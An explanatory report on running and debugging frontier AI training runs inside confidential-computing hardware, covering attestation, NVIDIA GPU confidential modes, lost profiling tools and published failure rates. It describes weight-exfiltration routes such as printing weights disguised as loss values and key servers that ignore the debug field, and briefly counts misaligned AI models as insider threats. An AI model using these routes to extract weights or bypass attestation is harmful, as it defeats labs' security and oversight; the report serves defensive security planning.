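# Operating and debugging frontier AI training runs without access to plaintext

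## Who operates a confidential training run, and what is hidden from them?

Confidential training means training an AI model inside hardware that keeps the computation unreadable to the people who run the machines. It relies on confidential computing, which protects data while a processor is working on it. Meta, Microsoft and Google are building services on this technique that answer users' questions with a finished model, according to *OTRO* (2026), a paper on privacy in such services. A training run needs far more attention from its operators than these services do. An operator is anyone who runs or repairs the machines or the job: the cloud host's staff, the AI lab's infrastructure engineers, its researchers, or the support team of a vendor such as the chip maker NVIDIA.

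Suppose a training run on several thousand GPUs hangs. No error message has appeared, but the loss curve, which normally updates every few seconds, has not updated for ten minutes. The on-call engineer would ordinarily log in to a few of the machines, attach a debugger to the stuck program and list the functions each process is executing. If that failed, the engineer would save and examine a copy of the program's memory, which would contain pieces of the model, some training text and the lab's code. In a confidential run, the engineer may not be allowed to read any of it, and how soon the run restarts then depends on whom the lab meant to exclude.

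### A training run, step by step

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to predict the next piece of a text. Training adjusts the weights. In each step, every GPU runs the model on a different batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions were. The intermediate values the model produces while making these predictions are called activations. The GPU then works backwards through the model to compute the gradient, which measures, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly.

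Since the GPUs saw different examples, they hold different gradients, and they have to agree on one update. They do this in a collective, an operation that many GPUs must enter together to exchange data. In the collective known as all-reduce, N GPUs with gradients g₁ to g_N each come away with the average, g = (g₁ + … + g_N)/N. Each GPU then applies the same correction, in its simplest form

w_new = w_old − η·g

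where w stands for the weights and η, the learning rate, is a number that researchers choose. Choices of this kind are the run's hyperparameters. The largest models do not fit on one GPU, so engineers also split the model itself across many, and activations travel between the chips along with gradients.

Such a run is synchronous, so no GPU begins the next step until the exchange has finished. One GPU that has crashed or is waiting for something else can leave thousands idle. Engineers call this a hung collective, and it is one plausible explanation of the stalled run above. To limit the work lost in a failure, the program periodically saves a checkpoint, a file that holds the weights, the running averages kept by the update rule and the run's position in the data. After a crash, the engineers restart from the last checkpoint and repeat the steps since then, so every recovery involves a complete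 copy of the model.

### What the hardware does

Computers have long encrypted files on disk and messages on the network, but data in memory stayed readable because the processor has to work on it. Whoever controlled the underlying system could read it too. Confidential computing closes that gap by running the program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a region that the hardware isolates from the machine's owner (Nertney and Mandakolathur, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, 2025). *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI lab Anthropic, lists three properties of a TEE: even the operating system's kernel cannot read its memory; breakpoints, traces and performance counters do not work inside it; and it can produce a signed proof of the code it is running.

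Confidential computing for AI usually uses a confidential virtual machine (CVM), which puts a whole virtual computer, including its operating system and applications, inside a TEE. Designs that protect a single process run into size limits, whereas a CVM can use terabytes of memory. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs can work with a CVM, which encrypts data before sending it to the GPU. The GPU then decrypts the data within its own protected memory. This hardware is on the market, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports results for both training and serving models inside a TEE, though on a single machine.

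The signed proof, called attestation, is how a lab decides whether to trust a machine that it cannot see into. It works roughly as follows:

1. As the machine starts, the hardware computes a cryptographic hash of the software that it loads. This short fingerprint is the measurement, and any change to the measured software gives a different one.
2. The hardware signs a report containing the measurement, with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
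3. A key server belonging to the lab checks the signature and compares the measurement with a list of approved values.
4. If they match, the server sends the key that decrypts the weights or the data, encrypted so that only this TEE can open it.

A measurement describes what the machine loaded. If the approved software allows logins, an engineer can log in, and nothing they type afterwards will change the measurement. A TEE keeps out the machine's owners, but it does not keep out people whom the software inside admits. Calling a run confidential is therefore not very informative without specifying who is excluded.

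### What there is to hide

Plaintext here means the readable form of anything that the protection covers. Most accounts start with the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) argues that they concentrate everything expensive about a model in one object that can be copied, and cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the hardware to run them and the model's architecture, which might be inferable from the weights. A checkpoint taken halfway through a run is already a working, though weaker, model, so theft is a risk well before the run ends.

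Much training data comes from public sources or commercial aggregators, so RAND regarded it as less under a lab's exclusive control. But some is personal, medical or financial, and privacy law restricts who may see it. The choice and weighting of sources is also know-how that a competitor would want. An adversary who can reach the data could also use it to plant a backdoor, which is why *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists a model's inputs among the assets to protect.

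Dumps of gradients and activations can reveal a model's weights, though an engineer may think them harmless. Anyone who has the starting weights and every update can add them to get the final weights. Activations can reveal a layer's weights directly. If the layer computes y = Wx, where x is the input and W is the weight matrix, then someone who records the outputs for as many linearly independent inputs as x has entries can find W by solving a system of linear equations. Real layers are more complicated, but a memory dump taken in the middle of a step contains the weights anyway, usually along with the text of the current batch.

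Code and hyperparameters are valuable, small and easy to steal. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. They also found that knowledge of these methods is much harder to contain than weights, since it sits in code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and a glimpse of a screen can be enough to leak it. A stack trace, the list of functions that a stuck program is executing, can also leak this knowledge, because it can show how the lab builds its models even if it contains no numbers from them.

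### Three ways to draw the line

Labs that speak of confidential training may have any of three arrangements in mind.

| Case | Whom it shuts out of the plaintext | Who can still log in | Who can debug with memory and data in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | The cloud host's staff | The lab's infrastructure engineers and researchers | The same people |
| (b) | The cloud host and the lab's own infrastructure staff | A small group of cleared researchers | That group only |
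| (c) | The cloud host, the infrastructure staff and the researchers | Nobody, in ordinary operation | Nobody, short of an emergency procedure |

In case (a), the lab rents machines and does not want the host to read its work. The lab's engineers control the software inside the CVMs and can build a login into it, so an on-call engineer can connect, attach a debugger and read memory much as on any other cluster. This removes most of the debugging problem. However, certain profiling tools stop working for everyone once the GPU's protections are on, and the host's technicians can still replace broken machines but can no longer help by looking inside the CVMs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the host usually also keeps administrative controls that let its staff shut down, duplicate or reconfigure a machine they cannot read.

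Physical access is a weak spot in case (a). The host's technicians can handle the hardware, and Thiergart and colleagues note that makers of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from their threat models. Current products therefore protect a lab better against a curious or compromised administrator than against a determined technician with tools.

In case (b), the lab's infrastructure engineers still start jobs, move them off bad machines and watch the telemetry (the logs and metrics that the system emits), but they cannot open a session on a machine that holds plaintext. The engineer on call has to work from the telemetry or wake a researcher who has access but may know much less about networks and drivers. Running the job in a confidential virtual machine (CVM) is not enough to keep infrastructure engineers away from plaintext. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov et al., 2026) points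 out that administrators of Kubernetes, the software that many organisations use to schedule jobs across machines, can reach the contents of CVMs, and infrastructure staff typically hold those rights. It adds protection around the application itself, on top of the virtual machine.

In case (c), researchers lose access as well. Only approved programs touch the weights, tensors and data, and people see only what those programs release. This setup can hide what the researchers' code produces, above all the weights, but it cannot sensibly hide a hyperparameter from the person who chose it. The engineer on call can restart from a checkpoint, read the permitted telemetry or run a preapproved diagnostic program.

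In all three cases, a vendor's support staff start without access. In case (a), the lab may give them access or send them a crash dump. Stricter regimes forbid this. RAND's third security level, for instance, allows no third-party service to access the weights.

### Why a lab would shut out its own people

That level is one of five that RAND defined by the kind of attacker a lab could likely resist. Security level 3 (SL3) covers criminal syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees. SL4 covers the standard operations of leading state hacking groups, and SL5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND's reason for excluding staff applies even to loyal employees, because an outsider who steals an employee's credentials or takes over their laptop gets the employee's access. In the breach at LastPass, a password-manager company, attackers exploited a flaw in a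 media program on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years. An infrastructure engineer with a login to every training machine is an attractive target even if they are loyal.

At RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3), even authorised users should not have direct read access to the weights in normal work. They use interfaces that make copying hard. RAND allows at most 100 people to run arbitrary code with a limit on its output, 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. It noted that popular debugging software does not meet these requirements because it gives full access to the weights.

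Ordinary debugging works poorly under the output limit. RAND's example was a server that returns 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying out the 80 gigabytes of memory on one NVIDIA H100, a common training GPU, would take about 23 years. An engineer could still run an analysis on the server and export a short answer, but that requires tools written in advance.

RAND's SL4 explicitly includes confidential computing, with a TEE that runs only audited, signed code, but describes it for serving a finished model. The code decrypts the weights, runs the model and releases only the response. RAND discusses training more under SL5, where it expected training to take place on a completely isolated network, with at most 50 gigabytes a month leaving by all routes combined, less than the memory of one H100. RAND also wrote that staff should never breach security policy to restore a system, for example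 by connecting an outside device to debug a critical failure.

The March 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues turns SL5 into detailed requirements. It places training, and all other work that needs direct access to the weights, in "Weight Enclaves", isolated zones where only tested and signed code may run. Interactive coding environments are banned there, which rules out improvised debugging sessions. Sensitive operations on the weights need two authorised people, at least one of them from the highest of five clearance tiers. The draft also counts misaligned or compromised AI models as a form of insider threat, but it does not yet include measures specific to them.

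None of these sources fully specifies case (c). The SL5 draft still admits cleared people to the rooms, in pairs, and RAND's isolated network lets a few engineers look at weights as long as they cannot carry them out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic come closest. They suggest that a lab with a dangerous model may want to keep its weights from everyone, including itself, from the start of pretraining. They name training inside a TEE as one way to do this, but leave its design outside the scope of their paper. The literature gives good reasons for case (b) and points towards case (c), but does not settle how to engineer it.

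Security specialists also disagree about whether restricting access is worth the lost productivity. Of about thirty experts RAND interviewed, some held that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The measures that would reduce productivity most were the most controversial, but the experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next step. The speaker in *Security*, a 2025 talk on data centres and model weights, guessed that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and stressed that no lab says so publicly.

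### How training differs from serving a finished model

The program that serves a model is a good candidate for a locked box. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe it as a generic loader that fetches encrypted weights, decrypts them and answers requests. The same program can load many models, and every party can inspect it because it contains no secrets. They say a well-designed loader "might not require frequent changes", so reviewers could approve its measurement once and not need to review it again for some time.

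Training code is often itself secret, and researchers change it often, altering the method, the data mixture and the monitoring as they learn how a run behaves. If the measurement covers the training program, every edit changes the measurement, and somebody has to approve the new value before the key server releases the keys. RAND's SL4 asks for at least 24 hours between proposing and adopting a change to code that handles weights, so that several people can see it and object. Read literally, this rule would cover the training loop, so even a one-line fix would wait at least a day while the cluster sat idle or repeated work from an old checkpoint.

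The people who write the code may be the same people case (c) is supposed to keep out. RAND warned that an engineer who can run a model with an arbitrary loss function, and read the loss, can easily extract the weights. The engineer defines the "loss" as the value of the first weight, prints it, then does the same for the second, and so on. Each output looks like the loss values that every training run reports. If researchers can approve their own programs, attestation will certify even a program that prints the weights. Case (c) therefore needs either a reviewer who did not write the code or limits on output that hold whatever the code does. The lab must have one of these in place before the run first breaks.

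## What does confidential computing switch off for engineers?

Even engineers who can log in to a confidential machine lose some of their usual tools. Ordinary debuggers still work on the CPU side of a confidential virtual machine (CVM), but NVIDIA blocks everyone, including the customer, from using some of the GPU's measurement tools because an outsider could use them to learn about the computation.

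### The three GPU modes

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have three confidential computing settings, described in the company's post introducing the feature on the H100. With CC mode off, the GPU works as usual. With CC mode on, all the firewalls around the GPU are active and its performance counters are disabled. DevTools mode re-enables the counters so that developers can find out why their software runs slowly under confidential computing.

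NVIDIA's descriptions of DevTools differ. The H100 post calls it a partial mode "with security protections disabled", while Nertney and Mandakolathur wrote that all the encrypted paths stay in use and only the counters are turned back on. Both can be true. DevTools keeps the encryption so that engineers can measure the delays it causes, but a lab should not treat anything on a GPU in this mode as protected.

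The cloud host controls the setting and can change it with a command from the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, or through the server's separate management controller. But a change takes effect only after the GPU resets, and the firmware clears the GPU's memory during a reset. A dishonest host therefore cannot switch a running job into DevTools mode and read the weights.

If a run slows down at step 40,000, the lab's engineers cannot read the performance counters on the GPUs where the slowdown is happening. They have to stop the job, have the host reset the GPUs, restart in DevTools mode and hope the problem returns. DevTools mode leaves the GPUs unprotected, so if the engineers want to keep the real model and data off them, they also need a dummy model of the same shape, which may not reproduce some slowdowns.

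### Tool by tool

Confidential computing (CC) mode turns off the GPU's **performance counters**, which are registers that count events such as memory accesses. Engineers read them to learn whether a slow piece of code is short of memory bandwidth or of work. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that CC mode disables them because someone could use the same counts to infer what the GPU is doing.

**Event timing.** CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform for GPUs, lets a program place markers called events in the GPU's work queue and measure the time between them. Asad and Grunseid found that under CC mode the measured time can be negative when data travels through the bounce buffers, the areas of shared memory where the CPU and GPU leave encrypted data for each other. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Operations Guide* (2025) lists the timing function as "Inaccurate. Not recommended".

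Bad timings can also make a program slower. Some AI software times several versions of an operation and uses the fastest, but under CC mode those timings are meaningless, so it may choose a slower version.

It is less clear whether event timing is permanently disabled. Asad and Grunseid describe the restriction as intentional, meant to stop attackers from learning secrets through timing. But in the August release notes for its *Trusted Computing Solutions*, NVIDIA (2025) lists event timing among the functions that "might be enabled in a future release", not among those it calls incompatible with confidential computing. So engineers may get it back, perhaps in a coarser form.

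**Kernel tracing.** A GPU kernel is a function that runs on the GPU. A trace lists when each kernel started and finished, and gaps between kernels show when the GPU was waiting. Profilers collect traces through an NVIDIA library called CUPTI. NVIDIA's *CUPTI Result Codes* lists an error for profiling and tracing, which "are not allowed when confidential computing mode is enabled".

Nsight Compute, one of NVIDIA's two main profilers, examines single kernels in detail. According to NVIDIA's *Known Issues* for the tool, it does not support profiling while the GPU is in "any Confidential Computing mode". Read literally, that includes DevTools mode, even though DevTools restores access to the performance counters.

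**Nsight Systems** is a profiler that draws a timeline of a whole program, with the CPU's and GPU's work side by side. Published accounts conflict on how much of it works under confidential computing (CC). In the release notes for the first general release of CC on the H100, NVIDIA (2024) listed the profiler's GPU tracing as supported, along with CUPTI and GPU crash dumps, but ruled out cuda-gdb, its debugger for GPU code. In its operations guide of late 2025, NVIDIA wrote that firewalls block Nsight Systems in CC mode. Asad and Grunseid ran it in 2026 and found that it works, except that its GPU tracing turns itself off.

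The answer depends on the mode and the software version:

- With CC mode on, on Blackwell GPUs with driver 595.71.05, Nsight Systems starts and records the CPU's activity but no GPU kernels. This is what Asad and Grunseid observed, and it fits NVIDIA's remark about firewalls if that remark concerns the GPU half of the tool.
- On eight H100s joined in one CVM, an arrangement that NVIDIA calls Protected PCIe, the August 2025 release notes for driver 580 list Nsight as unsupported.
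- In DevTools mode, Nsight Systems does trace GPU work. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 2026.6.1 describe a bug in that combination, which NVIDIA could hardly have found if tracing did not work.

The 2024 notes do not name a mode but probably refer to DevTools, because the earlier H100 post presented DevTools as the way to run Nsight Systems.

If the traced program uses libcrypto, a common encryption library, Nsight Systems may crash when the program exits and lose data. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's encrypted transfers go through libcrypto, so confidential jobs are likely to be exposed to this bug. NVIDIA suggests ending the profile before the program exits, or adding a command that makes the program wait for the GPU just before the exit. Nsight's faster, hardware-based tracing does not work in virtual machines, so a CVM has to use the older software method.

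**Memory handles.** A program can give another program a handle that lets it open the first program's GPU memory directly. Programs use handles to share data without copying it, and an inspection tool could use one to look at a tensor while the job runs. NVIDIA's operations guide rules out passing handles beyond the trust boundary. Two programs inside a CVM with a single GPU can still exchange them, but on Protected PCIe the functions for doing so return an error. The Protected PCIe restriction does not seem to carry over to Blackwell, where Asad and Grunseid's eight-GPU software exchanged handles.

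A cloud technician can normally read a GPU's control registers and memory from outside the virtual machine. To study how the H100 prevents this, Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) instrumented the only part of its software whose code is public. Their paper, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, describes a filter that exposes only a small subset of the registers. It also describes a protected region, which can cover about 90% of the GPU's memory, that outsiders cannot read directly. The CVM also encrypts the commands it sends to the GPU. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, CC mode disables JTAG, a hardware debugging port, and limits the management controller to basic health data, so a technician can still see that a card is failing but not what it was computing.

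### CPU debug settings and what attestation shows

The CVM around the GPU relies on a CPU feature, either Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or AMD's SEV-SNP. Both have a debug setting that is fixed when the virtual machine starts. Under TDX, the setting is an attribute of the virtual machine, and if it is on, the host's software can read and change the machine's private memory and registers. Under SEV-SNP, it is one bit in the guest policy, a short list of rules that the processor enforces. If the policy allows debugging, the host can ask AMD's security firmware to decrypt the machine's memory.

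CPU debug mode therefore opens the CVM to the host, the one party that all three arrangements in the previous section shut out. A lab engineer with a login gains little from it. It helps mainly when a CVM hangs before anyone can log in, and a lab can investigate such hangs on a test machine that holds no secrets.

In debug mode, the processor still computes the measurement and signs the report. The debug setting appears in that report as a separate field, outside the hash, so a debuggable CVM and a production CVM that load the same software have the same measurement. If a lab's key server compares only the measurement with its approved list, it will release the keys for the weights to a debuggable CVM, whose memory the host can read. The server also has to check the debug field and refuse the keys when debugging is allowed.

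DevTools mode on the GPU is similar. According to NVIDIA's release notes from 2024 and 2025, attestation will clearly identify a GPU in this mode and the check will fail. But DevTools mode also removes a safeguard. With CC mode on, the driver accepts no work until the attestation software or a user sets a "GPU-Ready" bit. In DevTools mode the bit is already set, so a job that skips attestation will start without any warning. Software inside the CVM can still query the driver for the GPU's mode, since NVIDIA's management library has a value for DevTools, listed in NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing definitions*.

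### Measuring a Blackwell machine without a GPU trace

Asad and Grunseid's benchmark is a good test of how far an engineer can get without these tools. They ran the same work with the protections on and off, on one server with eight B200 GPUs, to find out where the lost time went.

Measuring how long each submission of work to the GPU took required turning on a GPU debug mode, presumably DevTools. Runs in debug mode showed where the time went, but the mode slowed the machine, so the speed figures came from separate runs without tracing.

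Asad and Grunseid also had to reboot between runs. If several programs had used a GPU at the same time, it could stay in a bad state afterwards, showing 100% utilisation while doing less work and drawing more power. In one early run, confidential computing appeared to add 16% overhead to a workload where the real figure was 2%. They treat this as advice for benchmarkers, not as a limit on deployed systems. But utilisation is one of the few GPU readings still available in CC mode, and in this case it showed a faulty GPU as fully busy.

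In place of the missing tools, they used:

- the GPU's global timer, a hardware clock that a program can read directly, which they also built into the software that picks the fastest version of an operation;
- ranges, which are named markers that a programmer writes into the code to show when, for example, the loading of a batch begins and ends;
- profiling of the CPU inside the CVM, including the system calls that carry commands to the GPU;
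- throughput, measured from start to finish with an ordinary clock.

Asad and Grunseid call some of these methods "host-side". In GPU programming, the host is the CPU that sends work to the GPU. Here that CPU sits inside the CVM, so the cloud company's staff could not use these methods from outside.

These tools were enough to trace a slowdown to its cause. Asad and Grunseid first wrote a very small test program and found that handing one kernel to the GPU took 3.45 microseconds with the protections off and 15.7 with them on, a difference of about 12 microseconds. They then ran vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, on one GPU. Each step took 4.51 milliseconds without the protections and 6.79 with them. The difference was 2.28 milliseconds, and

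2.28 ms ÷ 12 µs ≈ 190 submissions per step.

vLLM splits each step into about 185 pieces, so the extra cost of submissions accounts for essentially the whole slowdown. The fix was to hand over the work in fewer pieces.

Utilisation and power readings also helped once the machine was clean. In one single-GPU test, turning the protections on cut utilisation from 74% to 57% and power from 687 to 543 watts, because the GPU was waiting for encrypted copies to finish. When several GPUs worked together on one model, the protections raised utilisation but lowered throughput. Asad and Grunseid took this to mean that the GPUs were busy encrypting the traffic between them. An engineer could use a dashboard to tell these two causes apart.

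Engineers would have to remeasure the 12-microsecond figure for each configuration, because it came from a single GPU and rose to about 31 when all eight GPUs shared one CVM. The vLLM example also involves a finished model. But in their eight-GPU training tests, Asad and Grunseid traced the slowdown to encrypted traffic between GPUs, which submission counts do not capture. They also had full access to the inside of the CVM, as a lab's engineers do in case (a). In case (b), an infrastructure engineer could use the same methods only if someone had built the timers and ranges into the software beforehand and allowed their output to leave the CVM.

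### Faults that the protections add

Confidential computing also breaks in ways that an ordinary cluster does not, and some of these faults look like bugs in the training code.

The most serious limitation comes from AES-GCM, the method used to encrypt data between the CPU and GPU. It needs a number called an initialization vector (IV) for each message, and security fails if the same IV is used twice under one key. The hardware counts upwards to avoid repeats, and when it runs out of IVs, transfers fail and the application crashes. In the 2024 notes, NVIDIA advised restarting the confidential virtual machine (CVM) because the software could not yet replace the key while a job was running.

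The documentation doesn't make clear how soon the IVs would run out. The IV is 96 bits long, and Nertney and Mandakolathur put the limit at about 2⁹⁶ messages, which would take about 2.5 trillion years to reach at a billion messages per second. Nobody would list the problem as a known issue if that were the real limit, so the usable counter must be much smaller, perhaps because part of the IV identifies the sender. The release notes don't give its size. Large training runs probably use up the IVs faster than a single server does, because a GPU with the protections on cannot exchange data directly with a network card, and traffic between servers has to pass through the encrypted link between GPU and CPU.

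By August 2025, NVIDIA had partly fixed this. Its software could replace keys (key rotation) on single H100s, but not on single Blackwell GPUs or on Protected PCIe, where IV exhaustion still crashed the application. Neither problem appears in the operations guide from a few months later, but the guide is a list of deployment tips, so the omission is weak evidence of a fix. A lab planning a long run on Blackwell should ask NVIDIA whether its driver version supports key rotation.

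Key rotation also interrupts work. According to NVIDIA's notes for CUPTI 12.9, a rotation halts all traffic that uses the key, and the GPU accepts no new work on the affected channels until the rotation finishes. The application cannot see this directly. In a synchronous training run, a pause on one GPU holds up all the others, and to an engineer it would look like a slow or faulty machine. CUPTI can report a timestamp for each stage of a rotation, but its error code suggests that CC mode blocks CUPTI, in which case the timestamps are available only in DevTools mode. Without them, an engineer might suspect a rotation when pauses recur at regular intervals or after similar amounts of traffic.

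Other faults concern starting and restarting, and careful configuration avoids most of them:

- When no program is using a GPU, its driver normally shuts down. In CC mode this destroys the session keys, and the GPU accepts new ones only after a reset that wipes it. NVIDIA's guide tells operators to keep the driver loaded with a setting called persistence mode.
- If someone clears the GPU's ready bit after attestation, the driver will not load again until the whole virtual machine resets. NVIDIA still listed this in late 2025.
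- Alibaba Cloud warns that a confidential server with eight GPUs may fail to start if it has too many network interfaces or data disks. They share a region of unencrypted memory that is at most 1 GiB by default. The GPUs are not to blame, since Asad and Grunseid found that GPU transfers do not use this region.
- The GPU supports only a limited number of simultaneous CUDA contexts, roughly one for each program using it. In 2024 the limit was 18. NVIDIA's later guide says that it depends on the system. A diagnostic program running next to the job uses up one of them.

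NVIDIA has fixed some problems, including one in version 2.26.2 of NCCL, its collective communication library, that could make applications on Protected PCIe run up to 10% slower. Version 2.26.3 corrected it. An engineer who sees an unexplained slowdown should check the software versions before suspecting the hardware.

### What is left for engineers

The table assumes that CC mode is on and that the engineer can run programs inside the CVM, unless a row states otherwise.

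| Tool or signal | What is lost | What is left | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU performance counters | All of them | Utilisation and power, which can mislead after a bad shutdown | DevTools mode with a dummy model |
| CUDA event timing | Reliable durations | The GPU's global timer | Global timer, or ordinary clock time over many steps |
| Kernel tracing (CUPTI, Nsight Systems) | Start and end time of each GPU kernel | System calls and other CPU activity | Named ranges, small test programs, or DevTools mode |
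| Nsight Compute | Detailed profiles of single kernels, apparently in DevTools mode too | Nothing on the protected GPU | The same kernel on dummy data with CC mode off |
| cuda-gdb | Stepping through GPU code, according to the 2024 release notes | Debuggers for CPU code | The same code on dummy data with CC mode off |
| GPU memory handles | Any use across the trust boundary, and all use on Protected PCIe | Sharing between programs in the same CVM on other setups | Checks built into the training program |
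| The host's access to the GPU | Most registers, protected memory and JTAG | Basic health data | Replacing the card, or help from someone inside the CVM |
| The host's access to CVM memory | All of it, unless the CVM started in debug mode | Starting and stopping the machine | A test CVM in debug mode that holds no secrets |

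## How often do large training runs fail, and what do engineers examine?

How much the missing tools matter depends on how often runs fail and what engineers need to see when they do. Few labs publish figures on this. Meta and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, have released the most detailed ones, and several smaller open projects have described their problems at length.

### The published record

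*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) contains the best-known record, from Meta's training of Llama 3 405B. In 54 days on 16,384 H100 GPUs, training stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, for maintenance or for changes to the configuration or data. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Automation handled nearly all of the unexpected stops. Engineers had to intervene significantly only three times, and the cluster still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training.

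Older runs were interrupted much more often for their size. Meta's records for OPT-175B list over 40 interruptions within two weeks on 992 GPUs, according to the survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024).

Meta's newest figures come from *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), which lists 678 interruptions of a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. Hardware again caused 78% of them, but the most common fault had changed from GPU processors to GPU memory, which accounts for 22.9%. Meta now isolates misbehaving GPUs more aggressively, and faulty processors account for 7.4%.

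*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers two production models, each trained on 9,600 GPUs. One was a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, which uses only part of its weights for each piece of text, and the other was a dense model, which uses all of them. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 504 newer B200 GPUs that trained Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model.

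To compare these runs, the last column below gives GPU-hours per unplanned interruption. A higher figure means a more reliable cluster.

| Run | GPUs | Period | Unplanned interruptions | GPU-hours per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 | Two weeks | Over 40 | Under 8,400 |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 54 days | 419 | 51,000 |
| ByteDance, dense model | 9,600 | Three months | 155 | 134,000 |
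| ByteDance, MoE model | 9,600 | One month | 94 | 74,000 |
| Meta, recurring job | About 32,000 | Not given | 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers | 83,000 |
| Solar Open (Lablup) | 504 | 55 days | 17 | 39,000 |

The comparison is rough because ByteDance counted the incidents that its automated system resolved, which may not be all of them, and the Meta figure assumes eight GPUs per server. Still, no recent cluster is nearly as fragile as the one that trained OPT.

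This improvement may not hold on larger clusters. Salpekar and colleagues estimate one failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. Scaling up their rate at 32,000 GPUs in proportion would give one about every 50 minutes, so the estimate implies that the failure rate grows faster than the number of GPUs.

Small runs also run into trouble. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware problems almost every week while training a 65-billion-parameter model on 480 GPUs. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes engineers having to resubmit their job by hand after every error. By contrast, the open project Marin trained a 32-billion-parameter model on Google's TPU chips with "no mysterious hangs, no collective-op debugging", according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). Google makes and rents out those chips, so it had an incentive to publish that result.

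### Four kinds of trouble

A hard failure stops the program and leaves an error message or an exit code. In a hang, the program is still running but makes no progress. In a slowdown, the run progresses more slowly than normal. With numerical trouble, the machines run at normal speed but the numbers go wrong. The loss may jump or turn into NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid calculation). Faulty hardware may also return wrong results without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption.

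Wan and colleagues counted incidents in all of ByteDance's language-model training jobs over three months, so their paper is the best source on how common each kind is.

| Kind of trouble | Incidents | Share | Time to find or fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard failure | 39,687 | 71.7% | About a minute to notice, 2 to 15 minutes to locate |
| Hang | 5,506 | 9.9% | Over an hour and a half by hand, in one case |
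| Slowdown | 442 | 0.8% | No figure |
| Numerical trouble (NaN) | 148 | 0.3% | 71 minutes on average to fix |
| Engineers restarting on purpose | 9,582 | 17.3% | About a minute |

The count covers 778,135 jobs and averages fewer than one incident per ten jobs, so many of the jobs were probably small or short. In the two 9,600-GPU runs, hangs and slowdowns together made up 15% of incidents for the dense model and 18% for the MoE model.

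Meta's figures also include hangs, with 9.0% of the 678 interruptions being timeouts in which a watchdog timer expired on a hung collective. A hung job may log nothing until the timer expires, which Wan and colleagues say takes 30 or 60 minutes with NCCL, NVIDIA's collective communication library.

**Slowdowns** are almost certainly far more common than 0.8%. A slow job does not stop, so it may never enter a list of incidents. Lablup cites Wu et al., who found that slow machines affected 59% of jobs using 512 to 1,024 GPUs in large clusters and delayed them by 35% on average. Lin et al., also cited there, found slow GPUs in 42.5% of jobs but attributed them mostly to uneven workloads and software pauses, not broken hardware. On Lablup's cluster, operators did not measure the speed of each training step, so they noticed slow machines only by comparing one session with another. Three of the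 63 machines accounted for more than half of the times operators left a machine out of a job.

Numerical faults are rare but take the longest to explain. Meta attributed six of Llama 3's interruptions to silent data corruption, and Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). In Meta's newer job, numerical errors and silent corruption caused 37 interruptions, or 5.5% of the total. Engineers traced them to seven servers, and each investigation took from several hours to several days. ByteDance needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the GPUs behind one such fault.

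Replacing hardware does not always help. To stop a series of loss spikes, Marin's engineers tried several ways of limiting the size of each update, then rebuilt the optimizer's saved state and tried a different optimizer. The spikes disappeared only after they changed the model's architecture.

The symptom often does not show whether the infrastructure or the training code caused a failure. Over one month, Wan and colleagues traced 26 hangs in jobs with more than 2,000 GPUs, 21 to infrastructure and five to the lab's own training code. But they traced 41 of 62 illegal memory accesses to the code. In case (b), only the researchers can look, and nobody knows at the start whether they or the infrastructure engineers need to.

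Deliberate restarts were more common than hangs, slowdowns and NaN values combined. Engineers stopped runs to speed up the code, change the data or alter the algorithm. ByteDance already holds non-urgent changes until the next failure, or for 24 hours by default, so RAND's one-day wait before adopting new code would mainly burden urgent fixes.

### What an hour of diagnosis costs

Suppose that each GPU fails once in five years on average, that failures are independent, and that nothing else in the cluster ever breaks. Five years is 43,800 hours, so a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has a failure every

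43,800 h ÷ 100,000 = 0.438 h ≈ 26 minutes.

The assumption is reasonable for an illustration. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* puts the failure rate for an H100 at about one per 50,000 hours, or one every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. According to *MCCL* (2026), if each link between a GPU server's network card and its switch lasts five years on average, a cluster of that size loses its first link in under half an hour. At these rates, GPU and link failures together would interrupt the run about every 13 minutes. Meta's estimate of 18 minutes falls between the GPU-only and combined figures.

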